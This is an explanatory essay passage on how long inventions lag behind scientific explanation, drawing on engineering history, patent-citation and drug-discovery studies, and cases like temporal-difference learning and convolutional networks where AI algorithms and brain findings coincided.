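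### When does science help the search most?

The value of k depends on the problem. Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson's *Science as a Map in Technological Search* (2004) treats invention as a search through combinations of components. It suggests that science can help inventors find useful combinations and avoid useless ones, and can encourage them to continue after failures, as the steam tables encouraged Parsons. Fleming and Sorenson expected science to help most when the components are strongly coupled, so that changing one alters how well the others work.

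An inventor who changes one part at a time can miss a better design when the parts interact strongly. Suppose a design scores 5, changing either of two parts alone lowers the score to 3, and changing both raises it to 9. The inventor tries each change separately, sees the score fall, and keeps the original design. Someone who knows how the parts interact would change both.

Engineers at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, ran into this when they tried to reduce the drag of air-cooled engines. From 1927 Fred Weick's team tested ten arrangements of engine cover, or cowling, ranging from no cover to one that enclosed the whole engine. The enclosed engine stayed cool enough after the team adjusted the openings and added internal guides for the air, although most people had assumed it would overheat. The full cowling reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the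 best conventional one, and it raised the speed of one aeroplane from 118 to 137 miles per hour.

But when the engineers put the cowling on the wing engines of a three-engined Fokker, the aeroplane flew no faster. Hansen explains that the cowling's benefit depended on where the engine sat relative to the wing. Weick's team then tested 21 positions and found that the best was directly in line with the wing, with the propeller well ahead of it. The engineers found this interaction by measurement, but only after the disappointing flight test had suggested where to look.

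Fleming and Sorenson looked for the same pattern in about 17,000 American patents granted in May and June 1990. They used the patent office's technical subclasses to stand for components, and measured how easily inventors had combined each one with others in the past:

ease of combination = number of other subclasses it had appeared with ÷ number of earlier patents in it

They then estimated the coupling within each new patent:

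coupling = number of subclasses in the patent ÷ sum of their ease-of-combination scores

A patent with two subclasses that each score 0.8 has a coupling of 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25, while one with two subclasses that each score 0.1 has a coupling of 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10. Fleming and Sorenson counted a patent as drawing on science if it cited scientific publications, and judged its usefulness by how often later patents cited it. Patents that drew on science were more useful by this measure than other patents when coupling was high, but science made little difference when the components were fairly independent.

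These measures are indirect. Inventors may cite a paper they never used, and patent records leave out most failed searches. Inventors who consult science may also differ from other inventors in skill or money. Even so, the result fits the history fairly well and gives some support to a weaker version of Allen and Greaves's argument, in which science speeds up the search but is not essential.

An emotion changes attention, memory, bodily readiness and action together, so its parts are probably strongly coupled, and a good theory of emotion might save engineers a lot of time. But training changes all of a network's weights at once, so it can make some combined changes that someone working on one part at a time would miss. Training can still settle on a mediocre design, and nobody knows how far the patent result applies to it.

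### Where know-how runs out

Weick's successors eventually stopped making progress by measurement alone. Hansen describes an impasse in their experiments on cowlings and cooling between 1931 and 1934. From 1934 NACA's engineers took a more analytical approach to working out why cowlings behaved as they did, and by the start of the Second World War they had largely succeeded. They had built a prize-winning cowling years before they could explain it, but they had to understand it better to keep improving it.

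Smeaton reached a similar limit with steam. In 1772 he built a large Newcomen engine with many improvements, and Baracca calculates from Smeaton's data that it was still only about 1 per cent efficient. Smeaton had refined the parts but kept the basic arrangement, which Watt later changed by adding a separate condenser. Watt had no theory of thermodynamics either, but understanding where the engine wasted steam was enough to lead him to that design.

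Joel Mokyr makes the broadest case for this limit, which is part of the work that won him half of the 2025 economics Nobel. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025), he showed that innovations can keep generating further innovations only if people have scientific explanations of why they work. Before the Industrial Revolution, inventors often knew that something worked but not why, which made it hard to build on. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (Nobel Prize Outreach, 2025) points out that they also wasted effort on projects that a better theory would have ruled out, such as perpetual motion machines and turning other metals into gold.

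Living standards in Britain and Sweden barely rose between 1300 and 1700, despite windmills and the printing press. Over the past 200 years, income per person in both countries has grown by about 1.5 per cent a year, which doubles it roughly every 47 years. Mokyr attributes the change partly to closer contact between people who understood why techniques worked and people who knew how to use them. Steelmakers, for example, benefited from learning how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron.

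Mokyr's thesis supports the claim that sustained improvement requires explanations, and it is compatible with people building things they can't explain. Econlib's profile of Mokyr notes that James Hargreaves, who invented the spinning jenny, was a tinkerer who didn't rely on broader scientific principles. Mokyr thinks that without new explanations, inventions like Hargreaves's would have been a one-off burst. But a burst can last for decades and include the device a forecaster is interested in. Mokyr also thinks that growth needed skilled artisans and a society willing to accept change, so the historical record can't isolate the effect of explanations.

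Knowing why something works can also help an inventor persuade other people. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the monthly death rate among mothers fell from 18 per cent in April to about 2 per cent in June. Many doctors rejected his advice. Nobel Prize Outreach suggests they might have accepted it sooner if he could have shown that washing killed dangerous bacteria.

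The Royal Navy adopted a cure for scurvy and later lost it. Scurvy makes gums bleed and old wounds reopen, and it killed huge numbers of sailors on long voyages. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind took twelve sailors with the disease and gave each pair a different treatment. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. In 1795 the navy began to issue lemon juice widely, and within two decades scurvy had almost disappeared from its ships.

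Nobody knew that the juice worked because it contained vitamin C. Many people credited its acidity and used the words "lemon" and "lime" loosely. In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Limes are at least as acidic but contain much less vitamin C, and long storage and contact with air and copper destroyed some of that. For a while hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and sailors ate fresh food more often. Then about half the men on a British Arctic expedition of 1875–76 developed scurvy, although their ships carried lime juice. Many doctors concluded that citrus had never been the real cure, and some blamed tainted tinned meat instead.

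Either a theory of vitamins or a good test of whether a batch of juice still prevented scurvy would have prevented the mistake. In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich in Norway found that guinea pigs could get scurvy, which gave researchers a quick way to compare foods. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London used guinea pigs to show that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice. Chemists did not identify vitamin C until 1932.

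## How long are the lags when many inventions are counted?

A few famous devices may not be typical, so other researchers have measured delays across hundreds of drugs or millions of patents. The average delays they report range from about three years to more than forty, mostly because the researchers chose different start and end points.

### From papers to patents

Patents cite the earlier work they build on, mostly older patents but also some scientific papers. Economists use these citations to trace how science reaches industry. In one of the largest such studies, published in 2017, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University linked 4.8 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 with 32 million papers published since 1945.

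They measured how many citations separate each paper from the nearest patent. Suppose a paper appears in 1980 and a second paper cites it in 1988. A company cites the second paper in a 1995 patent application, and another company cites that patent in its own application in 1999. The 1988 paper and the 1995 patent each have a distance of 1 because a citation joins them directly. The 1980 paper and the 1999 patent are one citation further away, so each has a distance of 2. The delay to the 1995 patent is seven years from the 1988 paper and 15 years from the 1980 paper.

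About 61 per cent of the patents linked back to a paper through citations. Of the papers cited at least once, 80 per cent linked forward to a patent, according to Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017). The mean delay was 6.66 years when a patent cited a paper directly and roughly 20 to 23 years when six citations separated them, so each extra step added about three years. Jones concluded that discoveries produce benefits "in a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years in the future".

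Across 6,671 projects it funded between 2007 and 2016, the European Research Council found an average of 3.7 years between a paper and a patent application that cited it (Science|Business, *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited*, 2023). That average is probably too low, because patents had only a few years in which to cite the newest papers. *Beyond Citations* (2026), a comparison of business journals, says this problem is worse for patents than for papers because patent offices take 18 months to publish an application and another three to five years to examine it. Recent research therefore looks unused even when inventors are already using it.

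Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, used citations to scientific papers to study how ideas spread. They reported the most frequent lag instead of the mean, and it was about three years both between universities and between universities and firms. This figure isn't directly comparable with Ahmadpoor and Jones's, because a few very late citations can raise a mean a great deal without changing the most frequent value. Adams and his co-authors also found that science from the same field spread twice as fast in some industries as in others. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) notes that the delay from paper to patent also varies greatly between technologies.

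The lag can also change over time. Perrons, Jaffe and Le (2020), in *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*, found that the average delay between a scientific paper and a clean-energy patent that used it had risen since the 1980s from about five years to about eight. This may be because inventors have become slower to use new findings, or because they are drawing on more old ones. Only the first would mean that a new discovery now takes longer to reach a device.

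### Two American studies that disagreed

In the 1960s two American government agencies tried to trace new technology back to its origins. The Department of Defense had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963 and wanted to know which research had been useful. Its teams examined 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo and a cargo aircraft. They looked for advances that each system's predecessor had lacked and traced them to 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it.

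Chalmers Sherwin, the official who oversaw the project, reported that a recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95 per cent of the events. Only 0.3 per cent, or about two of the 710, came from undirected science, meaning research done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. The final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), put the delay at about nine years for basic research directed at a problem and 20 years or more for some undirected research.

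The National Science Foundation, which pays for undirected research, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study examined five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a way of trapping molecules in a frozen solid). All five originated in research with no practical mission. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), such research made up about 70 per cent of the events in the study and peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

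The two studies covered different periods. The Pentagon's teams counted only work done since the Second World War and excluded anything the older weapon had already used, so a missile designer's reliance on Newton did not count. The foundation's investigators went back as far as the 1850s, and anyone who traces an invention back far enough will find some basic science. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether to measure the lag for Newcomen's engine from Torricelli or from Clausius.

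They also gave each event equal weight. The transistor was one of the few Pentagon events that came from basic science, and it counted the same as a small improvement to a fuse. The Pentagon's report warned against drawing conclusions about the value of science as a whole. It added that people who wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier would probably not have invented the transistor without knowing quantum mechanics.

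IEEE Technology and Society Magazine defends the Pentagon's 20-year window on the grounds that the number of events fell steadily as the teams looked back beyond five years before development. If older science had mattered a lot, the count should have risen towards the 20-year limit. But the teams had about three months for each system and relied on people's files and memories, so they may have missed more of the older events.

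The Pentagon's study also found that about 41 per cent of the events behind the Lance missile, and 60 per cent of those behind the Minuteman II, happened after development of the weapon had begun. In at least three projects, including Lance, managers went ahead because they had been assured that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the dates of the events showed that it didn't. Designers had extrapolated too optimistically from earlier systems, and they produced the missing knowledge while they were building. This finding bears on forecasts more directly than the argument about basic science does, because it shows that experts can misjudge how much is still unknown and that work can start before the gaps in knowledge are filled.

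### Medicine

Medicine has some of the longest measured lags. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, studied 138 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2010 and 2014. Many drugs act on a known target, such as a receptor or enzyme. For 102 of the 138 drugs, research on the target followed an S-shaped curve, growing exponentially for years and then slowing. McNamee and her colleagues called the start of rapid growth the initiation point and the slowdown the established point.

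The median initiation point was 1974. The median time from initiation was 25 years to the established point, 28 to the start of clinical trials and 36 to approval. McNamee and Ledley (2017), in *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation*, applied the same method to 138 cancer drugs and found that the first approval came an average of 44 years after initiation.

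The FDA approved none of the 2010–2014 products before research on its target had reached the established point. This study supports the theory-first argument more than any other lag study does. But research can slow before scientists have a complete explanation, and a promising drug can prompt scientists to study its target. The 36 years also include a long period of testing in patients, when the developers already had a compound they hoped would work.

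Developers who began trials before the established point took 11.5 years to get from trials to approval, compared with 8.5 for those who began later. If those figures applied to a drug whose trials began five years earlier than they otherwise would have, development would take three years longer but still finish two years sooner. However, the figures cover only drugs that were approved, and early starters may have failed more often.

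*The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 studies of delays in health research and found that few were comparable, because researchers had measured different things at different points. The table shows the same problem outside medicine.

| Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| European-funded research | Paper | Patent application citing it | 3.7 |
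| Clean-energy patents | Paper | Patent using it | About 5, rising to 8 |
| US patents, one citation away | Paper | Patent | 6.66 |
| US patents, six citations away | Paper | Patent | About 20 to 23 |
| Weapon systems | Directed basic research | Use in development | About 9 |
| Five innovations in TRACES | Peak of undirected research | Innovation | 20 to 30 |
| Drugs approved 2010–2014 | Rapid growth of research on the target | Approval | 36 |
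| Cancer drugs | Rapid growth of related research | First approval | 44 |

None of these is exactly the lag from an explanation to the first working device. A paper may report a measurement or a method without explaining anything. An inventor may patent a device before it works well, but the FDA won't approve a drug until it has worked in patients.

### How long do possible inventions wait?

Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, instead counted the lag from when everything an invention requires was available, including materials and tools as well as science. He had the AI model Claude estimate two dates for each invention on a list of major inventions up to 1970: the earliest date when someone could plausibly have made it and the earliest date when making it would have been straightforward.

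(Roughly) Daily reprints much of Potter's account. Claude dated 166 inventions, and 150 of them appeared within 50 years of becoming straightforward. More than half appeared within ten years. Thirty had an average gap of over a century, and 29 of those date from before 1900. The safety pin is one of the few that seem to have been useful and possible long before anyone thought of them. Medical inventions had the longest lags and electronic ones the shortest.

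Claude also judged what had delayed each invention. Missing technology was the cause far more often than missing science. The aeroplane, for example, was delayed by the lack of a light engine rather than a theory of aerodynamics, while the transistor was delayed by the lack of a quantum theory of solids. But Losev built an amplifying crystal in 1922, before that theory existed, which is a reason to doubt that solid-state amplifiers in general depended on it.

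Potter describes the results as an AI's best guesses and does not vouch for their accuracy. The results also depend on hindsight, since what an invention required is much easier to identify after someone has made it. Even so, they suggest that a forecaster should ask which tools and materials are missing before assuming that a lack of scientific knowledge is causing the delay.

### Does knowing the target speed up drug discovery?

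Medicine is a good place to test whether knowing a mechanism speeds up invention, because drug developers search in two main ways. In a target-based search, they choose a molecule they believe matters in a disease and look for a substance that acts on it. In a phenotypic search, they test substances on cells or animals and keep those with the desired effect, whether or not anyone knows why they work.

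In 2011 David Swinney and Jason Anthony counted the new drugs the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008. Of 259 drugs, 75 were first in class, meaning they worked through a mechanism no earlier drug had used. Fifty of these were small molecules, the kind of compound found in most pills, and 25 were biologics, which are mostly large proteins such as antibodies. Phenotypic searches produced 28 of the small molecules and target-based searches only 17, even though the industry concentrated on targets during this period.

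Three years later Jörg Eder and two colleagues at the drug company Novartis reached what looked like the opposite conclusion. They extended the period to 2013 and found 113 first-in-class drugs, of which 78 came from target-based work and 33 did not. They could not place the other two in either group.

| | Swinney and Anthony | Eder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
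| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
| Small molecules found through a target | 17 | 45 |
| Small molecules found without a target | 28 | 32 |
| Biologics | 25, counted separately | 33 counted as target-based, 1 as phenotypic |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies counted biologics. Developers usually make an antibody to bind a molecule they have already chosen, so Eder's team counted nearly all biologics as target-based. If Swinney and Anthony had done the same, they would have counted 42 of their 75 drugs as target-based, more than the 28 phenotypic ones.

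The extra five years also mattered. The tools for target-based work, such as gene cloning and rapid automated testing, became available only between about 1985 and 2000. New drugs take decades to develop, so many of the results arrived after Swinney and Anthony's period ended.

Eder's team also used a narrower definition of phenotypic screening, which covered only tests of large and mostly random collections of substances. Such tests had produced only eight of the 33 drugs found without a target. Developers had found the other 25 by starting from a substance with a known effect, so most of the 33 still relied on earlier know-how. One of the 25 began with the sap of plants that people had used against warts since about 400 BC.

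Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years and found that target-based tests had produced only 9.4 per cent of approved small-molecule drugs. This figure is much lower than Eder's partly because it covers all approved drugs, not just first-in-class ones, and so includes many that predate the target-based approach.

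Eder's team found that the median time from the first relevant publication to approval was 20 years for target-based drugs and 25 for the others. However, all but four of the drugs found without a target originated before 1985. A project that began in 1990 could appear in the sample only if it finished within 23 years, while one that began in 1960 could take 53. The newer, mostly target-based projects would therefore look faster even if knowing the target made no difference.

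These counts also leave out failures. To measure how much a known target raises the chance of success, researchers would need to know how many substances developers tried by each method, and what it cost. A method with ten successes from a hundred attempts has a higher success rate than one with twenty from a thousand. Even as biology improved, the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a drug to market doubled roughly every nine years for six decades. Stricter regulation and the loss of easy targets may account for some of that increase.

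The drug data are clearer evidence that developers can succeed without understanding the mechanism. For nine of the 33 drugs that Eder's team classed as found without a target, the mechanism was still unclear or unknown in 2014. Regulators had approved them because trials showed that they worked and were safe enough. As with anaesthesia, though, this is weaker evidence about building a mechanism than about altering one.

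### What the averages hide

Studies of patent citations can detect only cases where the science came before the invention, because a patent can cite only papers that already exist. The Wrights could not have cited Prandtl's wing theory in their patent, because he published it 15 years after they flew. These studies therefore never find negative lags, however common they are.

Suppose five devices have lags of −50, −20, −5, +5 and +15 years. The average is −11, and the device came first in three of the five cases. Someone who looked only for papers cited in patents would find the last two cases and report an average of +10. Ahmadpoor and Jones's 6.66 years is a good estimate of how long science takes to reach a patent when it does so directly, but it isn't evidence that the science has to come first.

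A citation doesn't show that the inventor needed the paper, either. *Discoverability matters* (2026) points out that counting citations cannot distinguish a paper that shaped an invention from one that was merely cited. Patent examiners add some of the citations, and the inventor may never have read those papers. In a survey that Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues published in 2022, scientists judged that even in their own work, more than half of the papers they had cited had only a minor or very minor influence.

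Citations can also understate the role of science. Sherwin thought that undirected science reached engineers mainly through general theories, handbooks and university courses. An engineer who learned Maxwell's equations as a student will rarely cite Maxwell in a patent. The 39 per cent of patents with no citation path back to a paper may therefore include some that depended heavily on science and some that needed none.

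The averages also leave out discoveries that nobody has used. If ten discoveries were made in 2000 and people had used six of them by 2026, after lags of 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15 years, most lag studies would include only those six.

| | The six used discoveries | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lag | 7 years | At least 14.6 years |
| Median lag | 6 years | 12.5 years |
| Share used within ten years | 83% | 50% |

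The mean for all ten assumes that the remaining four will be used immediately, with a lag of 26 years, so the true mean must be higher. If one of them is never used, the mean has no meaningful value. The median is safer because it depends only on the fifth and sixth discoveries to find a use, and both dates are already known. A forecaster estimating the chance that a new discovery will lead to a device within ten years should use 50 per cent rather than 83 per cent.

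The loss can be much greater in practice. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed 101 discoveries published in leading journals between 1979 and 1983, each with a clear statement that it might lead to new treatment or prevention. By October 2002, 27 had led to at least one published randomised trial, and 19 of those had produced a favourable result. Five had led to a licensed treatment, but doctors widely used only one for its licensed purpose. An average lag based on those five would leave out 95 per cent of the sample.

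Discoveries that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years rarely led to one later. Discoveries with an author from industry reached clinical testing about eight times as fast as the others, perhaps because companies had the money to continue or had picked the discoveries that were easiest to apply.

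## For mechanisms that brains and AI systems share, which came first?

An emotion is a mechanism in the brain, so a forecaster would do better to take a base rate from mechanisms that work in both brains and AI systems than from drugs, weapons and patented gadgets, which have little in common with emotions. Only a handful of these shared mechanisms have a well-documented history, and most of them concern learning from rewards or recognising what is in a picture. For these, the device is a working algorithm, and the explanation is the finding that brains do something similar. A negative lag means that programmers had the algorithm before neuroscientists found its counterpart in the brain.

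### Temporal-difference learning

An animal can learn that a signal, such as a light, predicts food. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that it learns only when the outcome differs from what it expected:

change in prediction = learning rate × (reward received − reward predicted)

This explains a result called blocking. Suppose a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and an experimenter starts playing a sound along with the light. The rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts all the food and the difference between expected and actual food is zero. Siegel and Allan concluded in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (1996) that few models in experimental psychology had been as influential.

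Rescorla and Wagner's rule compares a prediction with the reward itself, which may come much later. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, analysed a method that compares each prediction with the next one. In its usual modern form:

error = reward + discount × next prediction − current prediction

new prediction = current prediction + learning rate × error

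The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. In Sutton's example, a forecaster estimates the chance of rain on Saturday each day, giving 50 per cent on Monday and 75 per cent on Tuesday. There is no outcome yet, so the reward is zero. With a discount of 1 and a learning rate of 0.2, the forecast for days like Monday rises to 50 + 0.2 × (75 − 50) = 55 per cent. A forecaster who waited for Saturday would raise it to 60 if it rained and lower it to 40 if it didn't. If the chance of rain was in fact 75 per cent, waiting would also give 55 on average, but the forecaster would learn later and less steadily.

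Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto drew on psychology. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, write that data on how animals learn predictions inspired the algorithm. But Sutton traces its earliest use to a draughts program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959, which was 13 years before Rescorla and Wagner's model. Samuel's program adjusted its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of the next.

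The program became good enough to rival human masters, though it sometimes got worse with practice. Samuel found that he could usually get it improving again by resetting its largest weight to zero. Sutton later suggested that it got worse because nothing in the procedure tied the value of a final position to winning or losing. He wrote that such methods had performed well with "no theoretical understanding of how or why they worked", and he proved that they converge on the right answer in some special cases. Programmers had therefore used the method for 29 years before anyone had much of a theory to explain problems like Samuel's.

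Physiologists, meanwhile, were recording from neurons in monkeys that release the chemical dopamine. These neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice. After several days in which a light came before the juice, they fired at the light and ignored the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, they fell almost silent at the moment it was due. If the juice is worth 1 and the discount is 1, Sutton's error matches all of this:

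| Moment | Reward + next prediction − current prediction | Error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 + 0 − 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 + 1 − 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Expected juice | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 | No change |
| Expected juice missing | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 | Pause |

Starkweather and Uchida call the match "exceptional". Many of the recordings dated from 1990 to 1993. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) had interpreted them in much the same way a year before the better-known paper. Montague recalls that journals rejected the 1996 paper seven times, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. The algorithm gave neuroscientists a possible interpretation of data they already had. From 1988 to 1997, the lag is minus nine years.

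Even then, the explanation was partial. The model Schultz and colleagues proposed needs the brain to keep track of the time since a signal, but they wrote that virtually nothing was known about how it does this.

Some neuroscientists now dispute the match itself. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. One group heard the tone about once a minute, and the other about once every ten minutes. The first group needed an average of 94 pairings of tone and sugar water to learn, and the second needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many pairings in the second group. Learning about electric shocks followed the same pattern.

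Standard temporal-difference models don't predict this, because the modeller is free to choose the learning rate. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which a reward prompts the brain to look back for what came before it. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, by supporters of that model, also rejects an experiment that seemed to count against it. But *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports new support for prediction errors from an experiment that replaced a mouse's water reward with direct stimulation of its dopamine fibres. If the critics are right, programmers have spent decades using an algorithm that brains don't use, and there is no brain finding from which to measure the lag.

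### Convolutional networks

In image recognition, the brain finding came first. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, which they called complex, responded to an edge at a particular angle over a wider area. In 1962 they proposed that each complex cell combines the signals of many simple ones.

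Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, copied this arrangement in a program he published in 1980. One layer looked for small features at every position in an image. The next layer responded if one of those features appeared anywhere in a small area, so the program could still recognise a digit that had shifted a little. Further pairs of layers combined small features into larger ones.

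In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar network to read handwritten postal codes. It applied the same small set of weights across the whole image, an operation called convolution. The network had about 65,000 connections but fewer than 10,000 separate weights to learn, which made training much easier. Real neurons have no known way to copy each other's connection strengths, and the training method, backpropagation, did not come from Hubel and Wiesel either.

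Fukushima's program came 18 years after Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 proposal, and LeCun's came 27 years after it. This is the best case for putting science first, but Hubel and Wiesel had explained only the early stages of vision. Nobody knew how later stages recognise a face or a chair, and there the engineers were ahead. In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that networks that were good at recognising objects also predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' higher visual areas better than earlier models did.

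In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls that convolutional networks became very popular for image recognition in 2013 and that companies deployed them widely within months. This happened 24 years after the postal-code reader, mostly because the networks needed faster computers and large collections of labelled pictures.

### Replay of stored experience

A program that learns from each experience once and then discards it wastes information. It also tends to forget, because a run of similar experiences can overwrite what it learned earlier. In 1992 Long-Ji Lin, then at Carnegie Mellon University, described a remedy called experience replay, in which the program stores each situation, the action it took and the result, and later trains on these records again. Lin's reason was practical, since some experiences are rare or hard to obtain.

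Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported something similar in rats. The hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, contains cells that fire when a rat is in a particular place. Cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. The engineering came first here, so the lag is minus two years.

A small change in the standard of evidence reverses the sign of the lag. In 1989, Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson had reported that individual cells that were busy during waking were also busier in later sleep. Measured from that finding, the lag would be plus three years. A stricter standard would require evidence that replay helps memory. Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues provided it in 2009, when they disrupted the brain activity that accompanies replay and found that rats learned a maze more slowly. Measured from then,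 the lag is minus 17 years.

Lin published his version of replay before Wilson and McNaughton's study of the hippocampus, so he didn't take the idea from their study. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind later described replay as biologically inspired, when they used it to train a program on dozens of Atari games in 2015.

### Distributional reinforcement learning

Ordinary temporal-difference learning predicts the average reward. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind published an algorithm that predicts how likely each possible reward is. A later version uses many predictors that react differently to good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. An ordinary predictor settles at 5, where its upward and downward corrections balance. One that triples every upward correction settles at a higher value, V:

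3 × (10 − V) = V − 0, so V = 7.5

A predictor that triples its downward corrections settles at 2.5. Many predictors that weight their corrections differently can together describe the whole range of likely rewards. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) say this approach can at least double the performance of some deep-learning systems.

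Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) write in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* that the algorithm's success in machines made them wonder whether brains used it too. They analysed a Harvard laboratory's recordings of dopamine neurons in mice that received drops of liquid of seven different sizes. A medium-sized drop raised the firing of 13 of the 40 cells and lowered that of 10. If every cell had predicted the average reward, they would all have responded in the same direction. The cells that reacted more strongly to better-than-expected rewards also tended to predict larger rewards, as they would if the brain used the algorithm.

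This is a good match, though much of the evidence comes from cells in different mice. The strongest test compares cells within one animal, and only one mouse had enough cells for that. In that mouse, the same drop raised firing in 6 of 16 cells and lowered it in 5.

Later studies have mostly supported the idea. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate cortex. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examines the striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 4* (2025) summarises the result as causal evidence that the brain computes a full distribution.

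The cause of the differences between cells is less clear. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* suggests they could arise if each neuron scales rewards in its own way. Burke and colleagues' results are a more basic challenge to distributional learning, because it relies on the same kind of prediction error as the older theory.

The lag is minus three years, from 2017 to 2020. The gap would be longer if we counted an earlier algorithm, since *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* credits the approach to pioneers who worked before it became prominent.

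### Reading the lags

| Mechanism | Working algorithm | Brain finding | Lag in years | Lag from other reasonable dates | What the designers borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning | 1988 | 1997 | −9 | −38 from Samuel's program; +16 from Rescorla and Wagner's model | A rule of animal behaviour |
| Convolutional networks | 1980 | 1962 | +18 | +27 to LeCun's network | The layout of a brain circuit |
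| Experience replay | 1992 | 1994 | −2 | −17 to +3 | Apparently nothing |
| Distributional learning | 2017 | 2020 | −3 | Longer if earlier versions count | Nothing beyond temporal-difference learning |
| Backpropagation | 1986 | None by 2026 | Beyond −40 | | The general idea of adjustable connections |

For four of the five mechanisms in the table, the algorithm came before the brain finding. This is evidence against the claim that nobody can build a version of a brain mechanism until neuroscientists have explained it. For the fifth, engineers needed only a rough sketch of a circuit.

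The most useful precedent for emotion-like control in machines is Sutton and Barto's use of psychology. They borrowed a regularity in animal behavior that simple experiments could show, and they didn't need to know which cells were responsible. The equivalent for fear would be a rule for how danger changes an animal's priorities. Psychologists could write such a rule without a complete map of the brain circuits for emotion.

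The table is a poor sample, however, because people write histories of mechanisms that turned out to match, which leaves out the failures. Backpropagation is included to correct for this a little. It trains nearly every modern neural network, but Francis Crick argued in 1989 that real neurons were unlikely to work that way, and nobody has yet shown that they do.

Brain findings that engineers have never used are also missing. Vernon Mountcastle reported in 1957 that cells in the cortex are arranged in columns, and no widely used AI method depends on this. If one appeared now, its lag would be +69 years.

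The negative lags also have a simple cause that has little to do with how hard brains are to understand. Neuroscientists often look for a mechanism in the brain because it has just worked in a machine, as Dabney and his colleagues did, so the brain finding has to come second. This doesn't save the theory-first argument, because the algorithm still worked without the brain finding. But a forecaster shouldn't treat lags of minus two, minus three or minus nine years as typical for mechanisms that weren't chosen because they matched in brains and machines.

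### Deep learning as a whole

By 2026 AI systems were writing software and proving new theorems. Their developers had built them without the deep understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary, and with little theory of how the systems themselves worked.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about theory but call present understanding "primitive". They write that people still train neural networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. Gaurav Sood, quoted in the blog post *Which came first, science or engineering?*, gives an example from 2013. The designers of R-CNN, a program that finds objects in pictures, had to choose how many regions of each picture to examine and how many numbers to describe each region with, and they justified these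 choices by how well they worked.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, made a similar admission in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that people are right to be concerned that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He compared training a model to growing a plant, and called the lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. That claim seems too strong, given how long anaesthetists have worked without an explanation of how their drugs work.

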